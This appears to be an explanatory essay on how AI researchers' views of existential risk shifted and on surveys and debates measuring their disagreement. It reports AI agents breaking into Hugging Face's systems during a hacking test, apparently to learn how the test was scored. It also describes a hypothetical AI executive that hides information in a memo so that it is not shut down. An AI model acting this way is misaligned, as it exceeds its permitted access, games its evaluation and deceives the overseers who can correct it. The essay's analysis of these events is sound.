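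Geoffrey Hinton had accepted much of the risk argument long before 2023. *The New Yorker* reported in 2015 that he did not expect human-level AI before 2070, but saw little precedent for less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. He continued his research because he found the prospect of discovery "too sweet". In 2023, he mainly changed his mind about how soon the danger would arrive.

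Bengio cites the same kind of evidence but gives more weight to his own psychology. In an August 2023 essay on his website, he wrote that he had known about the arguments about AI risk for years without taking them seriously enough. ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released the previous November, made the problem seem close. He thought he had avoided the problem partly because researchers want to feel good about their work, and he wrote that he was worried for his children and grandchild. He told the BBC that he felt "lost" over his life's work.

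Bengio's account is useful testimony about how a leading researcher can know an argument and not engage with it. But both men were recalling their earlier reasoning, and people tend to remember their changes of mind as more orderly than they were.

Hinton and Bengio's careers gave them unusual freedom to speak about AI risk. Hinton was 75 and said he was ready to retire. Bengio was younger, but few professors had a safer reputation. A doctoral student who announced the same views in 2015 would have risked much more.

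### One funeral at a time?

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents die and a new generation grows up with it. The economists Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin tested a version of this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They compared the small research areas of 452 eminent life scientists who had died while still active with similar areas whose leading scientists had lived.

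After a star's death, the star's collaborators published less in the area. Other scientists published about 8% more than they otherwise would have, and their additional papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Many of these scientists were newcomers who drew on different earlier work. The economists found little sign that the stars had used power over journals or grants to keep rivals out. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge the stars while they were alive.

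AI risk followed a different course, in which the established view lost ground without anyone having to die. Hinton and Bengio were the kind of scientists whose presence might have discouraged newcomers, but they changed their views and brought the newcomers' subject into the field. These two cases can't refute an average across hundreds of research areas, and the economists measured who published rather than what researchers believed.

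### What people would sign

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed at first, including Hinton, Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told *The New York Times* that it was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private.

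If he was right, the statement worked much as in Granovetter's threshold model. Hinton had spoken out four weeks earlier, and each well-known signature made it safer to add another. The organisers also proposed no remedy, so people who disagreed about remedies could all sign.

The Future of Life Institute made stronger demands. In March 2023 it called for AI laboratories to pause their largest projects for at least six months. In October 2025 it called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely, and strong public support.

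| Date | What signatories endorsed | Hinton | Bengio | LeCun | Company leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Research to make AI robust and beneficial | Yes | Yes | Yes | DeepMind's founders signed |
| March 2023 | A pause of at least six months | No | Yes | No | Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign |
| May 2023 | Treating extinction from AI as a global priority | Yes | Yes | No | All three signed |
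| October 2025 | A conditional ban on superintelligence | Yes | Yes | No | None of the three signed |

The three company heads were willing to say that AI might kill everyone, but not to ask for a halt to what they were building. These positions could be consistent if they thought a careful company should stay in the lead. But because they did not ask for a halt, they gave up little by signing in 2023. Ng later accused large companies of encouraging fear of AI to win regulations that would hurt their smaller competitors. A company head who wanted such rules might sign even without being worried, so these signatures are weaker evidence of worry than Hinton's departure from Google.

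### Recruitment and money

Sociologists who study the field emphasise organisation more than sudden insight. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes a community that grew out of effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk. It examines four of the community's activities: web forums and careers advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Each supports the others. A computer science student might join a campus group, read *Superintelligence*, take a job building language models, and follow safety research on the community's forums in the evenings. As such people moved into companies, universities and government, they brought the community's ideas with them.

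Funding helped make AI risk a respectable subject. The cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums through his FTX Future Fund in 2022, before his exchange went bankrupt. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed said that philanthropists also pay for journalism fellows in major newsrooms, some of whom already share the AI safety community's views when they arrive. She estimated that about a fifth of the people on *Time* magazine's recent lists of the most influential people in AI come from AI safety, and worried that readers would mistake their views for the consensus of the AI field.

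David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer for *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics considered work on existential risk "very fringe". Another researcher, Naomi Saphra, compared the suspicion it aroused to meeting someone who wants to recruit you to their religion. So the AI safety community built its own training programmes, forums and funding. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, had given over $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. Transformer discloses that Coefficient is also its own main funder.

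The field-builders do not deny any of this. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Asya, a grantmaker at Coefficient, reports that her team gave away over $150 million in 2025, and she wants more people to join the effort. She argues that if you persuade an equally talented friend to spend a career on an important problem, you roughly double what you could have done alone.

Her evidence includes a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. They were asked to name the four biggest influences on their careers, with no suggested answers. Sixty per cent named a programme or organisation that her team funded. University groups came first, with 82 mentions, and the careers advisers 80,000 Hours second, with 66. Yudkowsky's writing had 37 and Bostrom's 12. By this measure, meeting people influenced careers more than reading Yudkowsky or Bostrom did.

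Asya warns that her team found some respondents through the organisations it was evaluating, and that people may have given a funder the answers it wanted. The survey also left out anyone who attended a campus group and decided that the danger was exaggerated. It can't show how many recruits would have entered the field anyway.

Money made it easier for some researchers to act on an unusual belief. Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, considered AI safety "kind of weird and vague" and expected to go into finance until he met people who worked on it for a living. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that grants removed his worries about income and a stable career. Money could also have encouraged people to keep a belief they might otherwise have dropped.

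Ahmed and colleagues thought that understanding the community was crucial to evaluating its claims. Like the TESCREAL label, such understanding helps mainly in judging how many independent opinions there are. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) takes their study as a warning about "monoculture" in a close-knit group that relies on trust and reputation, and proposes that researchers publish their materials so that outsiders can challenge them. Publishing materials would address this concern better than tracing the community's funding.

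The same scrutiny should apply to people who are relaxed about AI. Transformer puts the computing cost of training one leading model in 2025 at hundreds of millions of dollars, more than Asya's team gave away that year. Companies that spend this much also recruit on campuses, and their employees have an incentive to think the product is safe.

### The warnings of 2026

Public worry about extinction receded for a time after 2023. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in an essay that "doomerism" had peaked in 2023 and 2024 and had often sounded like religion or science fiction. He complained that the fashion had since shifted too far towards emphasising AI's opportunities. In a passage quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), he wrote that the technology "doesn't care about what is fashionable" and that real danger was considerably closer than in 2023.

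On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) makes clear that the signatories wanted the means to slow down if necessary. Some headlines nevertheless described the letter as a call for a slowdown.

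SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories to the open letter on its first day, including Amodei. By 2 August, Willison (2026) reported 1,324, among them OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter as companies. Signing was therefore less risky for a junior engineer than the letter's subject might suggest. The endorsements also make the letter a poor measure of what employees would say against their employers' wishes.

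Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first proposal. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match that commitment, and that Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, according to the Indian news site ETV Bharat.

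On 28 September more than 20 researchers, including Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (GovAI, 2026). They argued that AI systems able to do AI research could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand who now work on the most advanced models, and compress years of progress into months or less. They asked governments to put auditors inside AI companies, consider a speed limit on new capabilities, and prepare for emergencies. They also cautioned that limited computing power, tasks that resist automation, slow training runs or diminishing returns could prevent the explosion, as Olson (2026) reported in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*.

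Horvitz, another co-author, had in 2009 chaired the panel that doubted an intelligence explosion, and seventeen years later he was asking heads of government to prepare for one. He may not have concluded that it would happen, but his panel had asked for a clearer definition and for research on how likely it was, and the 2026 paper supplies a definition and some evidence. The co-authors who were company employees signed in a personal capacity, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom, in *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

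Two developments probably contributed to this run of warnings. One was the automation of AI development. Anthropic reported that, by its own measurement, its systems were completing 26% of its AI research and development with only high-level supervision by August, up from 1% five months before. Amodei had already observed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models went in four years from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

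The other was a series of incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke out of the limits set for them. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) placed the employees' letter directly after this incident.

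To people who already accepted instrumental convergence, the agents' break-in looked like an early example of it, because nobody had given them that subgoal. A sceptic could instead say that the test was badly secured. Olson reported that in September OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents that outside evaluators would consider problematic, most of which had caused no known harm. The timing makes it plausible that the incidents prompted the letter, but the signatories said their reason was that companies believed they might be close to automating AI research. Nobody has published a survey of signatories that would distinguish between these explanations.

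### The dissenters

LeCun did not take part in the September paper, as HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI" sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie" periculoasă* pointed out. He has called fears of extinction preposterous. He thinks the desire to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence, and that engineers will make AI safe by gradual refinement, as they did with jet engines. He also thinks language models cannot reach human-level intelligence because they lack a working model of the physical world, and in September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy quoted him as calling them "not a viable path" to it.

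His first reason does not answer the argument from instrumental convergence, which does not assume that AI has an urge to dominate. His comparison with jet engines is stronger, provided that early failures are small enough to learn from. His record on language models is mixed. In 2022 he predicted that no text-trained model, however large, would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and models soon answered questions about this correctly. He may still be right about the limits of training on text.

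A single scale from sceptic to believer is misleading for people like Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and another long-standing critic of language models. He signed the 2023 call for a pause and argued that unreliable AI could do great harm in the wrong hands even if it was far from superintelligent. In September 2026, according to the Spanish newspaper Expansión, he was disputing that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was AGI.

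Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, present the most developed alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because factories, hospitals and governments take a long time to reorganise around an invention. During that time people can apply familiar protections such as monitoring, audits and limits on what a system may do. They also warn that drastic measures to keep AI out of the wrong hands would concentrate power and make society less resilient.

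AI companies may be an exception to this slow adoption. According to HotNews.ro, Hinton and his co-authors in effect reply that improved systems can start working on AI research as soon as they are built. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument then depends on how much the remaining obstacles, such as the need for computing power and real-world experiments, would slow these companies down.

Other critics object mainly to how much attention extinction receives. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) analyses the argument that this attention distracts from harms AI already causes. Someone could accept this argument about priorities and still think the risk is real.

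The dispute can still turn personal. The psychologist Steven Pinker declined a live debate as too confrontational and published his reasons for doubting the danger. On 6 October, Alexander (2026) replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable", but said he would respond to the arguments.

### Argument, capability, endorsement and money

Better arguments explain some of the change. *Superintelligence* gave academics something to cite and criticise, and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro had set out the case for instrumental convergence in 2008. But Hinton had acknowledged the control problem by 2015, and Bengio knew the arguments well before 2023, so new arguments can't explain why either of them changed his position when he did.

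Advances in capability fit the dates better. Opinion shifted after AI systems learned to recognize images and speech, again after ChatGPT and GPT-4, and a third time as AI systems took over part of AI research. Each advance made the first step of the risk argument more credible. None before 2026 gave much evidence about whether powerful systems would resist control, which may be why so many researchers came to expect advanced AI sooner without agreeing on the danger.

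Endorsement explains the speed of the change and the part of it that happened in public. It explains 350 signatures within a month of Hinton's announcement much more easily than it explains the announcement itself.

Funding explains how a few dozen people became a profession, but it explains less of the subject's rise in respectability in 2023. The FTX Future Fund, a large donor, collapsed in the same month that OpenAI released ChatGPT, yet the subject's standing rose faster than ever over the next six months. Earlier grants had already paid to train people who were ready to speak to reporters and officials, though, and other donors kept giving. Bengio launched an AI safety nonprofit with about $30 million of philanthropic funding in 2025, two years after he changed his mind.

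LeCun is the hardest case for all four explanations. He shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, knew the same arguments, watched the same systems improve and saw his closest peers sign. He had less to fear for his reputation than almost anyone. His senior job at Meta, which he held until late 2025, doesn't easily explain why he and Hinton disagreed, since Hinton had worked for Google for a decade. The clearest difference between them is their technical judgement of GPT-4. Hinton thought its learning method might be better than the brain's, while LeCun thought it had no understanding of the physical world.

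## How far do experts disagree about the risk, and does debate narrow the gap?

Hinton and LeCun watched the same systems improve and came to opposite conclusions, though they may not be typical of their field. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed thousands of other AI researchers since 2016. In its recent surveys, the median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or something about as bad, was 5% or 10%, but answers varied very widely. Another organisation has twice brought together people who were worried about the risk and people who weren't to debate it for weeks or months. Both times, the two groups ended almost as far apart as they began.

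### What AI researchers say

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest of these surveys, conducted in October 2023. The researchers invited about 18,500 people who had published at one of six leading AI venues the year before, and offered them $50 to take part. The invitation was vague about the subject so that people worried about AI would not be especially likely to accept. They received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%.

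One question asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It had three versions, and each respondent saw at most one, chosen at random.

| What causes the catastrophe | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
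| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are so much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Suppose ten researchers answer 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80%. Their median is 5% and their mean is 16.4%, close to the real figures for the first version. Removing the two highest answers would lower the mean to 5.5%, but the median only to 3.5%. The median describes a researcher in the middle of the profession. If we think each respondent is equally likely to have the right probability, we should adopt the mean, which gives a lot of weight to the person at 80%, who may have seen something the others missed or may just be pessimistic.

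About 68% of respondents thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of them still gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Many also had doubts about instrumental convergence. When Grace and colleagues listed eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have by 2043, the median respondent gave only one, "take actions to attain power", less than an even chance.

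About 55% of the researchers who answered a question about other people's concerns over AI risk attributed those concerns largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. They may have been thinking of the general public. But 38% of the survey's respondents themselves gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, so misunderstanding can hardly explain all the concern.

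### How the wording changes the answer

The second version of the question should have produced the lowest answers, or at least not the highest, because human extinction from losing control of an advanced AI system is a special case of extinction from future AI advances. Yet the people who saw that version gave a higher probability, and the samples were large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. Mentioning a loss of control may have made the catastrophe easier to picture.

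The three versions support each other in one respect. AI Impacts' *FAQ* points out that anyone who puts the risk at 5% within a century should put it at 5% or more with no time limit.

Wording had a much larger effect on forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive. Grace and colleagues asked some people when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every *occupation*. The first group's combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 and the second group's in 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close. Forecasts also depended on whether people had to name a year for a given probability or a probability for a given year. On the question about tasks, asking for a year put the 50% point 17 years away, while asking for a probability put it 34 years away.

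Grace and colleagues mention an even more extreme case, in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Those who first saw the odds of some other unlikely events gave estimates nearly a million times lower. People who aren't used to small probabilities may write "1%" to mean "very unlikely" until an example reminds them that they could answer "one in a million". AI researchers are more used to numbers, so they may be less easily swayed, but surveys of them are still too imprecise to reliably distinguish 5% from 10%.

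People may also be interpreting the question differently. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die. One face has a star, two are blank, and you can't see the other three. If someone asks how confident you are that a star will come up, you might say 1/6, because you know of only one. If they ask whether a star could come up, you might say 4/6, because four faces could have one. Similarly, two researchers who know the same things about AI could give different chances of catastrophe. One may say 1% because she counts only the dangers she has positive reason to expect, while the other says 20% because he counts everything he can't rule out.

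### The most recent figures

AI Impacts published its fourth survey in September 2026, but respondents answered it in December 2024, before the incidents and open letters of 2026. The survey team invited 19,874 researchers, heard from 2,052 (about 10%), and analysed 1,580 responses, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

On the first version of the extinction question, the median rose from 5% to 10% between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, and the mean rose from 16.2% to 18.3%. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, a small shift in opinion can double the median. For example, if the share of people answering 10% rises from 49% to 51% and everyone else answers 5%, the median rises from 5% to 10%. Across the three versions of the question in the 2024 survey, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, and 26% gave at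 least 25%.

Portfolio adds that the survey team thought researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies publish less than they used to at the venues where the team found its names. These researchers see new systems first and also have the most to gain from building them, so it is hard to tell which way their absence pushes the result.

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a newer, much smaller poll, in which the publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online in early October 2026. About 30% found it very plausible that an AI system able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, another 33% found it somewhat plausible, and 8% found it not plausible at all. Almost half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. We can't convert these answers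 into probabilities, because a person may find a 2% risk plausible.

### A panel of forecasters

AI researchers have no special training in prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), an American organisation that studies how to forecast well, surveys a panel of experts about AI. In one survey, it defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that if AI advances rapidly by 2030, the median expert sees a 10% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100, and a 15% chance of one from any cause.

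This 10% isn't comparable with the 10% from AI Impacts. It includes disasters that most of humanity would survive, it leaves out a permanent loss of control in which few people die, and it applies only if progress is rapid. An expert who thought rapid progress unlikely could give the same answer without being very worried.

However, FRI wrote in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Experts who accept this should give more weight to the rapid scenario, and so to the 10%. But the benchmarks measure what AI can do, and they don't show that experts have also misjudged what goals AI will have or whether people can stop it.

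### The persuasion tournament

Surveys record what people think before anyone has argued with them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, people who disagreed had to read and answer each other's reasons. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 people took part, about half of them experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The others were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about near-term events.

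The participants forecast alone at first, then in teams with others from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally after seeing another team's arguments. They could win money for accurate forecasts and for explanations that helped others forecast well. Forecasts for dates as distant as 2100 could not be checked in time to award prizes, so for those questions the organisers rewarded people for predicting one another's forecasts.

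*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023) reports "minimal convergence of beliefs" over the course of the tournament. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, about an eighth as much. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the hope behind the design was that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill at prediction would lead the two groups to converge on good estimates.

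The participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were. People who spend their time with those who agree with them may easily make this mistake, and sceptics could similarly underestimate others' worry.

*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a later report by the Forecasting Research Institute, found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. Neither group can therefore cite a better record on these questions as a reason to trust its forecasts over the other's. The questions covered several subjects and at most three years, so the result is weak evidence about which group is right about AI in 2100.

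### Eight weeks of argument

With 169 people and many subjects, the tournament might not have given anyone enough time on AI. In April and May 2023, FRI ran another study with 22 people, this time only on AI risk. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues divided them into two groups of eleven (*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*). The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two experts. The concerned group was all experts, recommended by the wider effective altruism community and by staff of Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

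In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. For eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts, and debated online and on video calls. The table gives each group's median answer or figure.

| | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
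| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Extinction or other severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The concerned group's estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and still 167 times at the end. Part of this small change came from events outside the debate, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out.

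The narrow definition of catastrophe kept the sceptics' estimate low. It covered only extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below a million or the world economy stayed below a trillion dollars a year. It excluded a future in which billions of people lived comfortably under machines they could not control, although that would be an existential risk in the usual sense. One reader of the results, who was about as worried as the concerned group, thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than other extremely bad outcomes and found the emphasis on it potentially misleading.

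The row about severe harm uses a broader definition that includes the death of half the population and a collapse in life satisfaction. With that definition and a thousand years instead of 77, the sceptics put the risk at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. Several sceptics objected to the idea that they weren't worried, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

### What would change their minds

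The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that events would settle by about 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates of the risk by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of how a fairly informative crux might work for a worried person who puts the risk at 25%. She thinks there is a 20% chance of some reassuring event, which would lower her estimate to 6.2%. If it doesn't happen, her estimate will rise to 29.7%. Her average future estimate is

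0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% ≈ 25%,

as conservation of expected evidence requires. An equally informative crux for a sceptic at 1% would raise his estimate to 3.37% if some alarming event happened, and lower it to 0.41% otherwise. Even if both of them got the news that moved them closer together, she would still be nearly twice as worried as he was.

One of the best cruxes for both groups was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI systems had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics would be more worried if it did, and the concerned group would be less worried if it didn't, because years of progress would have passed without the danger appearing. But the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

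Progress in many ordinary AI abilities and AI's effects on the economy in the next few years were, surprisingly, not strong cruxes. The sceptics already gave a 90% chance that AI would overtake people in most mental work by 2100, so a more impressive chatbot would only confirm what they expected, whereas Hinton and Bengio changed their minds when they saw what language models could do. To change their minds, the sceptics would need to see AI seeking power harmfully or lethal technologies being developed. The Hugging Face break-in of 2026 is closer to that kind of evidence than any argument was, so it would be useful to ask the same 22 people about it.

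According to Rosenberg and colleagues, four disagreements mattered most:

- how long it will take AI to go far beyond human ability in every relevant field
- how often AI systems will develop goals that might lead to human extinction
- whether killing every last human would remain difficult even for an advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger.

The sceptics therefore accepted the first step of the risk argument, that people may build advanced AI, but disagreed with the concerned group about how capable it would become and about every later step.

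### Why did they still disagree?

Unfamiliarity with the claims can't explain the remaining disagreement. The typical sceptic had spent 80 hours on the subject, more than twice as long as the typical concerned participant. Dylan Matthews, a journalist who wrote about the project, argued similarly that if people disagreed because they hadn't heard the other side's views, so much exposure should have changed their minds more. Nobody recorded how uneasy the participants felt, but people who can calmly discuss AI replacing humanity as the main force on Earth by 2450 would score near the top of Yudkowsky's scale. Inferential distance doesn't explain the disagreement either, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

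Shock may still have shaped the opinions participants held before the study. Superforecasters, who spend their spare time estimating the chances of wars and epidemics, may also be harder to shock than most people. The findings apply to those 22 participants and others like them.

A simpler explanation is that the two groups started from different assumptions about how fast the world changes. The sceptics tended to begin from the observation that it usually changes slowly, which makes the rapid extinction of humanity unlikely. The concerned group began from the extinction of many large mammals after humans, a more intelligent species, reached new continents. Both observations are true. The sceptics' observation is based on far more cases, but hardly any of them involve something more intelligent than people. The mammal extinctions are a closer match in that respect, but the mammals couldn't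 design humans or test them first, as people can with AI.

People who start with different estimates of the risk can stay far apart even if they agree about how strong each new piece of evidence is. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and an expert puts it at 25%, and both then see evidence that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as it is if one is not. If both update correctly, the sceptic moves to about 1% and the expert to about 77%, so the gap between them grows from 25 percentage points to 76.

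The groups also had different standards of evidence. The concerned participants were more willing to rely on a theoretical argument with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help predict the future. Scott Alexander gives a similar reason for ignoring clever arguments about ancient history. Distrusting such arguments is sensible for someone who forecasts elections and wars a year ahead, where clever theories often fail and are soon shown to be wrong. The two groups disagree about whether it also works for events without precedent. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest testing whether people who trust theoretical arguments forecast more or less accurately than others.

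Another weakness of forecasts about 2100 is that nobody can check them any time soon. In the tournament, the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They may have had good reason to expect the danger later, or they may have looked for evidence that supported what they already believed, with no results to prove them wrong. Sceptics can be equally sure of a tiny probability without risking being proved wrong soon.

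Both groups said they would learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues thought this was probably because people expect colleagues whose reasoning they trust to change their minds only for a good reason, though wanting to agree with friends could have the same effect. As in Granovetter's model, a group's views can stay the same because its members are waiting for one another to move, which might partly explain why so little changed in eight weeks. A later version of the study, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* with a subtitle about "the limits of adversarial collaboration".

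### Who took part

FRI chose the 22 participants because they disagreed strongly, so the gap between the two groups' estimates, 25% and 0.1%, doesn't show how divided experts are in general. The median estimate among AI researchers in the AI Impacts surveys falls between those two figures, although the questions differed.

Estimates of the risk depend at least as much on who is asked as on how the question is worded. In 2026 the nonprofit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda put it at 10% or more. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledged that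 they weren't representative. People from safety teams were over-represented, and most of those who agreed to talk had something to say.

Studies define "expert" differently. AI Impacts surveys people who publish technical papers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, also accepted policy advisers and governance specialists, and let people nominate their colleagues or themselves. Like Yampolskiy's preference for safety specialists, this approach may favour people who were worried before they entered the field.

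Grace and colleagues also found that respondents who had thought more about AI risk tended to be more worried. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a similar pattern. Here too, though, people may have thought more about the risk because they were already worried.

Temperament could also explain why some participants were sceptical and others concerned. Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that the sceptics spent longer on each question, met more of their deadlines and communicated a lot by email. Some early reviewers of the study guessed that the concerned participants might be more open to new experiences, but no one gave the participants a personality test.

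## What happens when AI researchers are shown the arguments?

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, explained two steps of the risk argument to 97 AI researchers and asked whether each was valid. More than half accepted each step at some point in the conversation, though many of them also objected to it. Two later studies gave researchers readings instead. In one, they preferred technical writing by other machine-learning researchers to philosophical arguments, and in the other, no short reading reliably changed their minds.

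### Ninety-seven conversations

Of the 97 researchers, 92 had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the leading machine-learning conferences, and acquaintances recommended the other five. Their median age was about 30, and 38 were doctoral students. The invitation offered money and didn't mention AI safety, so it was unlikely to attract people because they were already worried about AI. The sample may have been unusual in other ways. Gates recalled that fewer than 5% of the conference researchers replied, and that those who did tended to be friendly, sociable people who wanted to talk about their work, wanted the money, or had time to spare.

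The interviews took place nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Three-quarters of the researchers said at some point in their interviews that people would eventually build advanced AI, but more of them expected it in 50 to 200 years than within 50 years.

Each conversation lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates introduced the alignment problem, the problem of giving an AI the right goals, by describing an AI chief executive whose owners tell it to maximise profit without exploiting anybody, running out of money or causing side effects. Engineers don't know how to turn instructions like these into a precise mathematical goal. The researchers then heard the claim that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous.

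Gates used the same imaginary executive to introduce instrumental convergence, under the name "instrumental incentives". The executive notices that some of its plans fail because people shut it down. It needs their approval, and they want a one-page memo, so it writes one that leaves out whatever might make them object.

| | Alignment problem | Instrumental incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who responded | 95 | 91 |
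| Accepted the argument at some point | 55 (58%) | 55 (60%) |
| Rejected the argument at some point | 58 (61%) | 51 (56%) |
| Accepted it and never rejected it | At most 37 (39%) | At most 40 (44%) |

At least 18 researchers both accepted and rejected the argument about alignment, and at least 15 did the same with the one about instrumental incentives. The published analysis counted anyone who ever accepted an argument as accepting it, which produces a majority for both. Counting anyone who ever rejected an argument as rejecting it eliminates both majorities. Some of these researchers may have changed their minds as they talked, while others may have thought the argument sound but the danger manageable. One person did most of the labelling and knew what the study was about, and nobody systematically checked the labels.

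The wording also makes the answers hard to interpret, because each claim has two parts. Programmers know that software often fails to do exactly what its designers intended, so a researcher could readily agree with that part and still doubt that it is dangerous.

### What they objected to

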